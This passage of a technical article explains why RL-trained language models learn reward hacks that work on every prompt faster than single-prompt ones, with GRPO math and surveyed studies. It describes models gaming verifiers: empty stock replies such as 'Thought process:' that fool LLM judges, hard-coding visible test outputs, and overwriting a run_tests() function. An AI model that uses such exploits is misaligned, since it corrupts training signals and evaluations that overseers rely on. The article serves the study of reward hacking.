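# Why language models trained by reinforcement learning pick up a behavior rewarded on every prompt faster than exploits that work on single prompts

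## What are the two kinds of exploit, and how does training reward them?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a machine can check. The model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker scores each one, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The checker may compare a final number with an answer key, run a program against tests, or use a second language model to check whether the answer matches a reference solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the method as the basis of most open reasoning models.

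Checkers sometimes reward wrong answers. Training has no other way to tell whether an answer is right, so it reinforces a wrong answer that scored well exactly as it would a right one. Researchers call the result reward hacking. Some checker mistakes seem to do far more damage than others, and a large part of the reason may be how many prompts a mistake affects.

The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *verifier* is whatever scores those responses, and a *judge* is a verifier that is a language model. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier accepts and rewards, and an *exploit* is a behavior that earns reward through false positives.

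### A reply that pays everywhere and a program that pays once

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case, which arose by accident. The researchers were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset, with four sampled responses per question. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. It saw the question, the reference answer and Qwen2.5-7B's response, and replied YES or NO. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). After training, the researchers gave the model 5,000 separate questions. For 94.26% of them, the entire response was "Thought Process:", and for another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses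 correct.

The team then measured how often various judges accept ten such stock strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. Across five question sets, from general knowledge to olympiad mathematics, the judge from the collapsed run accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions. Averaged over all ten strings and five sets, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of these replies and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The commercial models accepted far fewer, averaging 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14.6% for GPT-4o. But Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a single blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

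Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges pass empty replies, even when given the reference answer, because the judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Their evidence partly supports this. When they removed the question from the prompt of Qwen2.5-72B, its average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended general questions. If this explanation is right, the content of the response has little effect on the verdict, which would also explain why the trick works so widely.

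Newer judges resist most of these strings, but not reliably all of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B accepts "Thought process:" on 3.2% of 471 mathematics problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%, while Qwen3.8-27B accepts each of the fourteen strings tested on at most 1.5%. Both judges' prompts omitted the question, which probably lowers the rates. For the strongest commercial models, the nearest evidence comes from a somewhat different test. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that manipulative text appended to a wrong response fooled GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 2.3% of the time.

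*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) describes a bug in a program ChatGPT wrote for task 58 of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks. The task asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program found the common elements and sorted them, but its last line converted the result to a set, which can undo the sort because Python sets don't preserve order. On the benchmark's own inputs the set happened to come out in order, as [2, 3] or [2, 3, 4], so the program passed. The researchers generated many more inputs, and one of them, with [6, 8, 1] as both lists, exposes the error. Their extended version of HumanEval averages 764 tests per task, compared with fewer than ten in the original.

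If a training run used the original tests as its verifier, the faulty program would earn full reward on task 58 whenever the policy wrote it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) calls this a standing reward for one wrong program on one task. The program would earn nothing on the other 163 tasks, because a function that intersects two lists solves none of them.

These two cases differ in *breadth*, the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts a given behavior. For the faulty program, breadth is 1 in 164, or about 0.006. For "Thought process:" under Qwen2.5-72B, it is between 0.67 and 0.91, depending on the questions. A *universal exploit* has a breadth near 1, and an *instance-specific exploit* has a breadth near 0. Many cases fall in between. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a mathematics checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is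 10,000 or larger, so the breadth of that exploit is the fraction of prompts with answers that large. Breadth depends on the verifier and the prompts as well as the behavior. "Thought process:" is accepted on 91% of grade-school problems under Qwen2.5-72B but on 1.5% of olympiad problems under GPT-4o.

Hard-coding is a general exploit, although each instance looks specific to one prompt. When a coding prompt displays some of its tests, a policy can write a program that returns the expected outputs for those inputs. The program is different for every task, so any one program has a breadth near zero. But copying the visible answers is the same behavior each time, and it is rewarded wherever the displayed tests decide the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar behavior on a logic benchmark, where trained models listed the label of each example instead of finding the rule behind the labels,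 on up to 74% of hard tasks for one model. Breadth is therefore best measured over behaviors rather than over the text of individual responses.

### One training step

The most common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One step goes as follows. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples a group of responses to each from the current policy; Lyu and colleagues, for instance, use 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The verifier gives each response a reward, here 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm then converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than the others to the same prompt:

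$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Finally the trainer adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The gradient points toward whatever parameter change would make that response more probable. A positive advantage moves the policy that way, a negative one moves it back, and the size of the advantage sets how hard the response pulls. Real implementations also limit how far a single step can go.

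Take a group of eight in which the verifier accepts exactly one response. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or about 2.47. Each of the seven rejected ones gets −0.354. Lyu and colleagues give the general form for an accepted response in a group of eight, with $q$ the fraction accepted, as $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. Working it through for other counts:

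| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

The calculation does not depend on whether the accepted response was correct. If seven responses are honest but failed attempts at a hard problem and the eighth is "Thought process:", the empty reply gets the 2.47 and training makes each honest attempt slightly less likely.

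In the top and bottom rows, all eight responses have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. This also means that GRPO can stop learning once a policy has collapsed. If the policy writes the same string all eight times, a judge that always gives the same verdict to the same input will reward all eight equally, and GRPO can't learn from that prompt until the policy happens to write something else.

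Zhao and colleagues trained the collapsed run with REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO with the same kind of update, and normalized the rewards. The exact advantages will have differed from those in the table, but REINFORCE also raises the probability of responses that score above average.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

A verifier that accepts some wrong answers may or may not produce exploits, depending on how its errors are distributed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly correct, and not on the question or the text of the response. An error is *systematic* if its probability also depends on the question or the text, for example because the verifier accepts anything that contains a certain word.

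Random errors mostly cancel. Let FPR be the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects. A wrong response earns FPR on average and a correct one earns 1 − FNR, so the average gap between them is

$$1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}.$$

If a grader randomly accepts 20% of wrong responses and never rejects a correct one, correct responses still earn 0.8 more on average. This weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it, and the model has no exploit to learn because every kind of wrong response is equally likely to be rewarded. Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, so tolerance to noise varies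 between models.

Systematic false positives behave differently because the policy can change how often they occur. Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a perfect checker that they had deliberately altered to accept some wrong answers. In one version, the checker also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but its true accuracy stalled below that of a clean run. In another version, the word was "python", and the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. In a version that accepted answers close enough to the right one, the false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. An audit of the verifier before training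 would have found a much lower rate, because the policy had not yet learned to cause the errors.

Both kinds of exploit take advantage of systematic errors in the reward. The faulty HumanEval program passes its weak tests every time, as reliably as "Thought process:" gets past a susceptible judge, and probably more so. Since neither error averages out, something else must explain any difference in how fast a policy learns the two exploits.

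### Why a universal exploit might spread faster

The proposed explanation makes three claims about why the number of prompts an exploit works on matters. One is that an exploit that works on every prompt gets updates that agree with each other. Lyu and colleagues use 32 prompts per step from a pool of 2,229, so any given problem comes up about once in 70 steps. An exploit tied to that problem is reinforced at most that often, and between those steps, exploits for other problems push the parameters toward other programs. A string that is rewarded on every prompt can earn reward in every batch, and each reward favors the same few words.

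Updates that reinforce a behavior rewarded on every prompt should also carry over between prompts. The reply "Thought process:" doesn't depend on the question, so making it more likely on a chemistry question probably makes it more likely on an arithmetic question too. But making a faulty list-intersection function more likely on task 58 should have little effect on the answers to task 59.

If both of those hold, a universal exploit needs few rewarded samples before it starts to become common quickly. Every reward reinforces the same behavior, whichever prompt it came from, whereas rewards for a thousand different bugs are split among a thousand different behaviors.

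Breadth cannot be the only cause, though, and two other factors could explain part of the effect credited to it. The first is *propensity*, the probability that the policy produces the behavior before reinforcement learning starts. Training can only reward what the policy writes, so a string that every judge would accept earns no reward if the policy never produces it. The second is length in tokens. "Thought process:" takes a handful of tokens, while a wrong program may take hundreds. The known universal exploits are often short as well as broad, so if a comparison ignores length, an effect of brevity could be mistaken for an effect of breadth.

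## Why does the average gradient favor a behavior that pays on every prompt?

Training averages its updates over many prompts, and this alone can make an exploit that works on every prompt spread faster than one that works on a single prompt. We can calculate how much faster in a small model that has an exact solution. The model leaves out almost everything about real language models, but it's fairly clear which of its assumptions real training breaks.

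### One behavior on M prompts

Suppose the training set has $M$ prompts. On each prompt, the policy shows some behavior with probability $p$ and otherwise gives an ordinary answer. The behavior could be the reply "Thought process:", or a different faulty program for each task. On average, it earns $D$ more reward than an ordinary answer. We track the behavior's log-odds, or *logit*, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is one half and about −6.9 when $p$ is 0.001.

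Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out what a single sampled response does to the logits. If the response has probability $P$ and advantage $A$, its own logit rises by $\eta(1-P)A$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The logits of the other responses fall in proportion to their probabilities. So the behavior's logit rises by $\eta(1-p)A_b$ on the share $p$ of samples that show the behavior, and it falls by $\eta p A_o$ on the remaining samples, where $A_b$ and $A_o$ are the average advantages of the two kinds of response. The expected change is

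$$p\cdot\eta(1-p)A_b \;-\; (1-p)\cdot\eta\, p A_o \;=\; \eta\, p(1-p)D.$$

The factor $p$ appears because training can only reward what the policy generates, and the factor $1-p$ because a behavior that is already nearly certain cannot become much more likely.

This is the update from one prompt. More generally, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, for a policy that faces many situations, the gradient on an action's logit in one situation is the share of visits to that situation, times the action's probability, times its advantage. If the $M$ prompts come up equally often, each one's share is $1/M$.

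If a single parameter sets the logit on every prompt, each of the $M$ prompts contributes $p(1-p)D/M$ to that parameter's gradient, for a total of $p(1-p)D$. If each prompt has its own exploit and its own parameter, each parameter's gradient is only $p(1-p)D/M$.

Most real cases should fall somewhere between these two, and a model with two parameters per prompt covers the whole range. Let the logit on prompt $i$ be

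$$z_i = \sqrt{k}\; s + \sqrt{1-k}\; u_i,$$

where $s$ is common to all prompts and $u_i$ belongs to prompt $i$ alone. The number $k$ is the overlap between prompts: it equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients of any two prompts' logits. The common parameter moves $z_i$ at $k$ times the full rate, and the private one adds $(1-k)/M$. Together they give the fraction of the full rate at which the behavior grows:

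$$c = k + \frac{1-k}{M} = \frac{1+(M-1)k}{M}.$$

At $k=1$ this is 1 and at $k=0$ it is $1/M$. With many prompts, $c$ is close to $k$ unless $k$ is tiny.

### How long the takeoff takes

For small steps, the logit follows the equation $dz/dt = c\,\eta D\, p(1-p)$, with $t$ counted in training steps. Since $p(1-p) = 1/(2 + 2\cosh z)$, the equation can be integrated directly. The time from a starting logit $z_0$ (below zero) until the behavior makes up half of all responses is

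$$T = \frac{2\sinh|z_0| + 2|z_0|}{c\,\eta D}.$$

The first term in the numerator equals $\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability. For a rare behavior, this term is roughly $1/p_0$ and much larger than the second term, so halving $p_0$ roughly doubles the wait.

With $p_0 = 0.001$, $\eta D = 10$ and $M = 1000$, the numerator is 999 + 13.8, or about 1,013. The behavior's probability reaches one half after about 101 steps with a fully shared parameter, and after about 101,000 steps with a private parameter for each prompt. The value 10 is arbitrary, but the ratio between the two times doesn't depend on it.

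| Overlap $k$ between prompts | Fraction $c$ of the full rate | Steps from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 9,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 51,000 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 101,000 |

An overlap of just 0.01 makes the takeoff eleven times faster than no overlap, because each prompt also gets a small push from the 999 others.

The growth also starts slowly and then speeds up sharply. In the fully shared case, the behavior takes about 50 steps to go from 0.1% to 0.2% of responses and 25 more to reach 0.4%, but only between one and two steps to go from 10% to 50%. Someone watching the outputs would see nothing for most of the run and then a sudden collapse, although the same equation governs both phases. Experiments on how many rewarded samples a behavior needs can test whether measured onsets follow the $1/p_0$ pattern.

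The slow start comes from reinforcement learning's use of the policy's own samples as training data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares a policy trained this way with one that learns from labeled correct answers. With labels, the factor $p$ disappears and only $1-p$ remains, because the policy is given the correct answer whether or not it would have produced it. By the same integration, a labeled behavior starting at 0.1% would need about 7.9 units of time to reach 50%, compared with 1,013 for the rewarded one.

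The update rule matters too. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem on which the plain update takes exponentially long even with exact gradients. Natural policy gradient, which rescales the update so that the probability factor drops out, avoids this difficulty. The paper's problem is a long chain of decisions with delayed rewards, so the exponential time probably doesn't carry over to a single graded answer. But the comparison suggests that the $1/p_0$ wait comes from the plain update and could shrink under another one.

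### Breadth has to beat the acceptance rate

So far the behavior has earned $D$ more than an ordinary answer on every prompt. Suppose now that the verifier accepts it on a share $b$ of prompts (its breadth) and accepts the policy's ordinary answers at an average rate $a$. A parameter that drives the behavior everywhere receives a push of $p(1-p)(1-a_i)$ from each prompt where the exploit works, with $a_i$ the acceptance rate of ordinary answers on that prompt, and a push of $-p(1-p)a_i$ from each prompt where it fails. The average is

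$$p(1-p)(b - a).$$

The behavior becomes more common only while $b$ is larger than $a$. If it is accepted on 85% of prompts and ordinary answers pass 40% of the time, the gap $b - a$ is 0.45 and the 101 steps become about 225. If ordinary answers pass 80% of the time, the gap is 0.05 and the takeoff needs about 2,000 steps. If they pass 90% of the time, training makes the behavior less common. Since $a$ usually rises as the policy learns to solve the tasks, an exploit that starts out rare can lose its advantage before it takes off.

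With Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, always answering "Thought process:" would get less reward than any policy that solves more than a few percent of the problems, while always answering only "{" would get more than most policies on most math problem sets.

The condition $b > a$ applies to a behavior that the policy can only turn up or down on all prompts at once. It doesn't apply to a faulty program for one task, because the program competes only with other answers to that task. If the program always passes and other attempts pass 30% of the time, the gap is 0.7, and the program becomes more likely at the slow private rate. A policy that can tell which prompts accept a phrase could likewise learn to use the phrase only on those.

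In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result about which outputs to a single prompt attract probability when the reward contains mistakes. In their model, each output $y$ has a feature vector, and its logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage times the squared length of that vector, plus a term for every other output that depends on how similar the two outputs' features are. The policy's average reward never falls during this kind of training, so an output whose reward is below that average at the start will have a negative advantage throughout. Such an output will generally not attract probability, however wrong its reward is, although high-reward outputs with very similar features can raise its probability along with their own. The condition $b > a$ follows if "write the phrase" counts as one output and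 its reward is its average over prompts. That last step goes beyond their proof, which covers one prompt with exact gradients and a linear model. They name the interaction between prompts as an open question.

They also show that wrong rewards on improbable outputs hardly change the outcome. The guarantee holds for a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the less probable those outputs must be, with the required probability shrinking exponentially. This fits the takeoff formula, in which a rarer exploit stays harmless for longer.

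Some evidence suggests that the threshold matters in practice. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models on instruction prompts, each with 13 different reward models (models trained to predict human preferences), and checked which accuracy score best predicted the gain in quality. The usual score counts a mistake whenever the reward model prefers the worse answer. A score that left out these mistakes when the worse answer still received less than the policy's average reward usually predicted the gain better. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the threshold explains only part of what happens. Giving less weight to examples with improbable outputs didn't consistently help, which is a little surprising if probability matters as much as the theory predicts.

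An exploit whose breadth lies between $a$ and 1 gets a higher average reward than the policy's current answers but a lower one than solving every task. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on an output with an intermediate reward if that output starts out much more probable than the best one. In their simulation, an output with reward 0.8 gained nearly all the probability before an output with reward 1 could become more likely. A stock phrase that a judge accepts on 80% of prompts would have the same early advantage over correct reasoning if the policy rarely reasons correctly at first.

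### Where the idea comes from

The idea that averaging favors whatever examples have in common was first used to explain why neural networks generalize. They can memorize thousands of images with random labels, yet when they train on real images they usually learn patterns that also hold for new ones. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this happens because the total gradient is a sum over examples. The sum is strongest in the directions that many examples' gradients share, so training changes the network most in those directions. *Gradient coherence* is the degree to which the gradients of different examples, or prompts, point the same way.

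*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model that has six inputs, each with its own weight. Each of the first five inputs is nonzero for only one example. Four of these examples are used for training, and the fifth is held out for testing. All the examples share the sixth input, which always has the same sign as the right answer. When the weights start at zero, the average gradient is 1/4 on each of the four training examples' private weights and 1 on the shared weight, up to a common scale. The shared weight therefore grows four times as fast, and the model predicts the held-out example fairly well. In a second dataset, the sixth input is always zero. The model still fits all four training examples, but it fits each through its own private weight and learns nothing that helps it predict the held-out example.

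This is the private-versus-shared comparison with $M = 4$. Chatterjee and Zielinski measure coherence by a number $\alpha$, the drop in loss from one small step along the average gradient divided by the average drop if each example could take its own separate step. For $m$ examples with identical gradients $\alpha$ is 1, and for $m$ examples with unrelated gradients it is $1/m$, so the loss falls $m$ times more slowly. In the six-weight example, any two examples overlap by one half, and $\alpha$ is 5/8. The formula for $c$ gives the same number, (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4. When all the gradients have the same length, $\alpha$ and $c$ are equal.

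Multiplying $\alpha$ by $m$ gives the number of examples, including itself, that a typical example helps at each step. Chatterjee and Zielinski computed this number while training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs. In a sample of 50,000 images, each image helped about 20 others for most of the useful part of training, with a peak of about 40. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, each image helped only one or two. Helping 20 to 40 images out of 50,000 corresponds to an overlap $k$ of roughly 0.0004 to 0.0008. Even real photographs are therefore close to the no-overlap end of the table, but their small overlap still makes learning 20 to 40 times faster than with no overlap.

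Two of their other experiments test the cause more directly. In one, they replaced half the ImageNet pictures with noise and updated the network with the median of three small batches instead of the usual average. The median discards a change that only one of the three batches supports. Ordinary training learned the photographs and the noise images almost equally well, but the median version learned only the photographs. In the other, they took images that the network reliably learns early and images that it learns late, and trained on one image at a time. The early images were no faster to learn this way, so their advantage depended on training alongside many similar images. The theory predicts this result if the speed comes from agreement between images rather than from each image being easy in itself.

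They also show that depth strengthens the effect. When each weight in the six-weight model becomes a product of two weights, an increase in either one speeds up the growth of the other. The gap between the shared and private weights then grows exponentially, whereas in the simple model the gradients keep a fixed ratio of four to one. In a related example, a unit connected to the shared input overtook a competing unit that started ten or twenty times larger, but not when the head start was large enough. The shared connection corresponds to an exploit's breadth and the larger starting size to its propensity, and either can outweigh the other.

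The measure can be misleadingly high because it averages over layers, as its inventors point out. On random pixels, AlexNet, an older network, reached an $m\alpha$ of 40, as high as ResNet-50 did on real photographs. AlexNet memorized the noise in its first layer, where the images' gradients were unrelated, but its later layers treated all the images alike, and there the gradients agreed. A single coherence figure for a whole language model could mislead in the same way.

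### An objection about timing

Carbonnelle argues in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) that the intuition behind coherent gradients holds only at the beginning of training, when the network gets most examples wrong. Once the network classifies the typical examples correctly, they contribute little, and a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient. In Carbonnelle's experiment with a small network and artificial data, the loss on the difficult examples rose during the first few steps. By about the sixth step, the difficult examples accounted for as much of the total loss as the typical ones and were pushing some groups of typical examples in the wrong direction.

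The objection is a good one for Chatterjee and Zielinski's question, which is about the network at the end of training. It is weaker against the argument about exploits, which concerns the takeoff. A behavior that appears in 0.1% of responses is in the early phase by definition, and its gradient keeps growing until it appears in half of them. The objection does apply after the takeoff. Once a universal exploit appears in nearly every response, its gradient shrinks toward zero, and the remaining gradient comes from the prompts on which the exploit fails. The policy might then learn something narrower on those prompts.

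### What real training changes

The derivation assumes a plain update that averages the gradients and multiplies the result by a fixed step size. Almost no one trains language models this way. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of responses, the Adam optimizer rescales each parameter's update separately, and most implementations clip large updates. All three change how fast the model learns an exploit, and two of them can considerably shrink the advantage of a universal exploit.

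Group normalization mostly speeds up both kinds of exploit. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $\hat p$ of the group is accepted, the accepted responses have an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$. (For one accepted response in eight this gives 2.65. The earlier table has 2.47 because it uses the standard deviation that divides by seven instead of eight.) If only the exploit earns reward on a prompt, normalization changes the push on its logit from $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, which is far larger when the exploit is rare.

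Small groups limit the gain, however. At $p = 0.001$, a group of eight almost never contains the exploit, and when it does, the exploit appears once. The expected push is then about $2.65p$, still proportional to $p$. The 101 steps in the example drop to roughly 40. Shared and private parameters speed up by the same factor, so the thousandfold ratio stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that under repeated GRPO updates, the success probability on each prompt converges to a fixed value above its starting value. The verifier defines success, so the updates reinforce a false positive just as they reinforce a correct answer.

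Normalization can also lower the breadth an exploit needs to grow. In a made-up training set, ordinary answers pass 5% of the time on the hard 35% of prompts and 60% of the time on the rest, and an exploit works only on the hard prompts. Its breadth is 0.35 and the average acceptance rate is about 0.41, so the plain update makes the exploit less common. In groups of eight with normalized rewards, an exploit response gets an average advantage of about +2.35 on the hard prompts and −1.13 on the easier ones. The average weighted by prompt frequency is about +0.09, so the exploit grows. When every prompt is equally hard and groups are large, normalization does not change the condition $b > a$.

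Adam is a bigger problem for the argument because it divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If every step used all $M$ prompts, a private parameter would receive a steady gradient $M$ times smaller than the shared parameter's. Adam would cancel this difference, so both parameters would move at the same speed and the behavior rewarded on every prompt would lose its advantage.

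Small batches restore part of the universal behavior's advantage under Adam. A private parameter then receives a gradient only on the steps that include its prompt, say one step in $N$. Relative to the gradient on such a step, its average gradient is $1/N$ and its root-mean-square gradient is $1/\sqrt N$. Adam divides the average by the root-mean-square, so the parameter moves at $1/\sqrt N$ of full speed. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, $N$ is about 70 and $M$ is 2,229, so a private exploit would move about eight times more slowly than a universal one under Adam, and about 2,200 times more slowly under the plain update.

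Studies of image classifiers find the same pattern. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021) compared full-batch Adam with plain gradient descent on data where each example had a feature common to its class and some noise of its own. Plain gradient descent learned the common feature and fitted almost none of the noise. Adam learned the common feature in the first few steps, then lost it and fitted the noise. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a two-layer network trained with Adam, the outcome depends on batch size. With large batches, the network does poorly on new data. With small batches, it fits the noise more slowly and keeps the common feature, and suitable weight decay (a constant pull of all weights toward zero)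 brings its error on new data close to zero. In the paper's tests of two standard networks on real photographs, test error also rose sharply with very large batches.

It isn't obvious how far this carries over to language models. Adam can cancel the averaging effect when each parameter is either shared or private to one prompt. In a language model, every weight receives gradients from every prompt, so Adam's divisor depends mostly on the whole mixture of prompts and very little on one exploit. Adam would then scale the shared and private directions by similar amounts, and the plain averaging argument should hold roughly. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two calculations.

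One of the two forms of clipping caps the length of the whole gradient. The average of $B$ identical prompt gradients is as long as each one, while the average of $B$ unrelated gradients is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt B$, so the cap takes effect first on batches whose prompts have similar gradients. When both kinds of batch are clipped, the shared direction gets $\sqrt B$ times as much movement as each private one, instead of $B$ times as much. For 32 prompts, this reduces the shared direction's advantage within a batch from 32 times to under 6.

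The other form, which GRPO takes from an earlier method called PPO, limits how much a batch can raise the probability of each token the policy wrote. A common setting stops rewarding any increase beyond 20%. If the limit held exactly, a one-token behavior would need at least 34 batches to grow from 0.1% to 50%, even if every prompt's gradient favored it. This sets a minimum takeoff time for the broadest exploits but doesn't slow the narrow ones, which grow much more slowly than the limit allows. The minimum isn't strict, because the limit only takes effect when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch.

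### Between full and zero overlap

The size of $k$ in a language model depends on where in the response the decisive choice happens. To produce the first token of a reply, the network turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and compares that with a stored vector for each possible token. In this last layer, the gradient of a token's logit with respect to its stored vector is the hidden state. So for a reply that begins with "Thought", the overlap between two prompts in that layer is the cosine between their hidden states. The hidden states must have something in common, because both encode that a reply is starting, but they also encode different questions, so the overlap is very unlikely to be exactly 0 or 1.

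For an exploit inside a program, the decisive token comes after a hundred or more others, and the hidden state at that point depends on the task and the code so far. Faulty programs for different tasks also need different tokens. Both facts should make the overlap smaller, though some of it may remain if the programs share a pattern, such as returning the expected outputs directly. Experiments that reward a behavior on some prompts and look for it on others can measure how much remains.

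Overlap can even be negative. Schaul and colleagues study a policy that chooses among a few actions in several contexts, with one weight per context and action and one bias per action that all contexts share. This is close to the two-parameter model, except that each context rewards a different action. A change to the shared biases that helps one context therefore hurts another, and with two contexts the cosine between their gradients is −1/2. If both contexts rewarded the same action, the same calculation would give +1/2.

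With negative overlap, whichever action is ahead slows the learning of the others, so the policy tends to learn them one at a time, with long plateaus in between. Schaul and colleagues find that, with two contexts and a policy that starts out performing badly, there is a more than 50% chance of starting in a region where one context improves while the other stalls or gets worse. With eight contexts, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. A thousand single-prompt exploits that each need different tokens in similar places could interfere in this way, and they would then grow even more slowly than the $1/M$ rate.

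## How does reward on one prompt change behavior on others?

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update from one prompt changes its behavior on the rest. Suppose the policy gives response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ and earns an advantage $A$. A plain update with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta A\,\nabla\log\pi(y'|x')$. If the step is small, the log-probability of some other response $y$ to some other prompt $x$ changes by about

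$$\Delta\log\pi(y|x) \approx \eta A\;\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'|x').$$

In the model with one shared parameter and one private parameter per prompt, the overlap $k$ stood for this dot product. In a real network, the dot product comes from the weight matrices. Take a matrix $W$ that receives a hidden state $h$ and outputs $Wh$. For a single token, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the direction in which the output would have to move to make that token more likely. The dot product of two such gradients is

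$$(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h').$$

An update therefore carries over through this matrix only if the two prompts produce similar hidden states and the two behaviors need a similar change in the output. If the hidden states have a cosine of 0.5 and the output changes do too, the gradients have a cosine of 0.25, and if either cosine is zero, nothing carries over.

The phrase "Thought process:" meets both conditions, while two bugs in two different programs usually don't meet the second. Hard-coding falls in between, because many hard-coded programs begin by comparing the input with a displayed example.

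Egashira and colleagues' policy never saw the same arithmetic problem twice, so its trigger word could become more common only if reward for using it on one problem made the policy more likely to use it on others.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested the role of shared parameters by comparing a tiny transformer with a control that had separate parameters for each problem. They trained the transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, which let them compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. They varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, so the false-positive rate stayed fixed. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% if each problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0%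 if all 64 had the same one. In the control, the number of problems with the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, so a typical run ended slightly below its starting point. With three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The learning rate therefore determined whether a shared exploit grew past its starting level, but hacking increased with sharing at every learning rate that didn't make training diverge.

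Li, Pandey and Chen also refine the condition that an exploit's breadth must exceed the acceptance rate of ordinary answers. A prompt pushes the policy toward or away from the wrong answer more strongly if its gradient overlaps more with the other prompts' gradients and if the policy already tends to give that answer on that prompt.

### Spreading in 325 coding runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how hacking spreads between programming problems in 325 GRPO runs, with more than 19 million responses in total. They trained two open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard problems from the puzzle site LeetCode. Each run had one of two loopholes:

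- **Overwrite** (305 runs, 992 problems). The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. The policy can write its own run_tests(), and a solution that passes it earns full reward.
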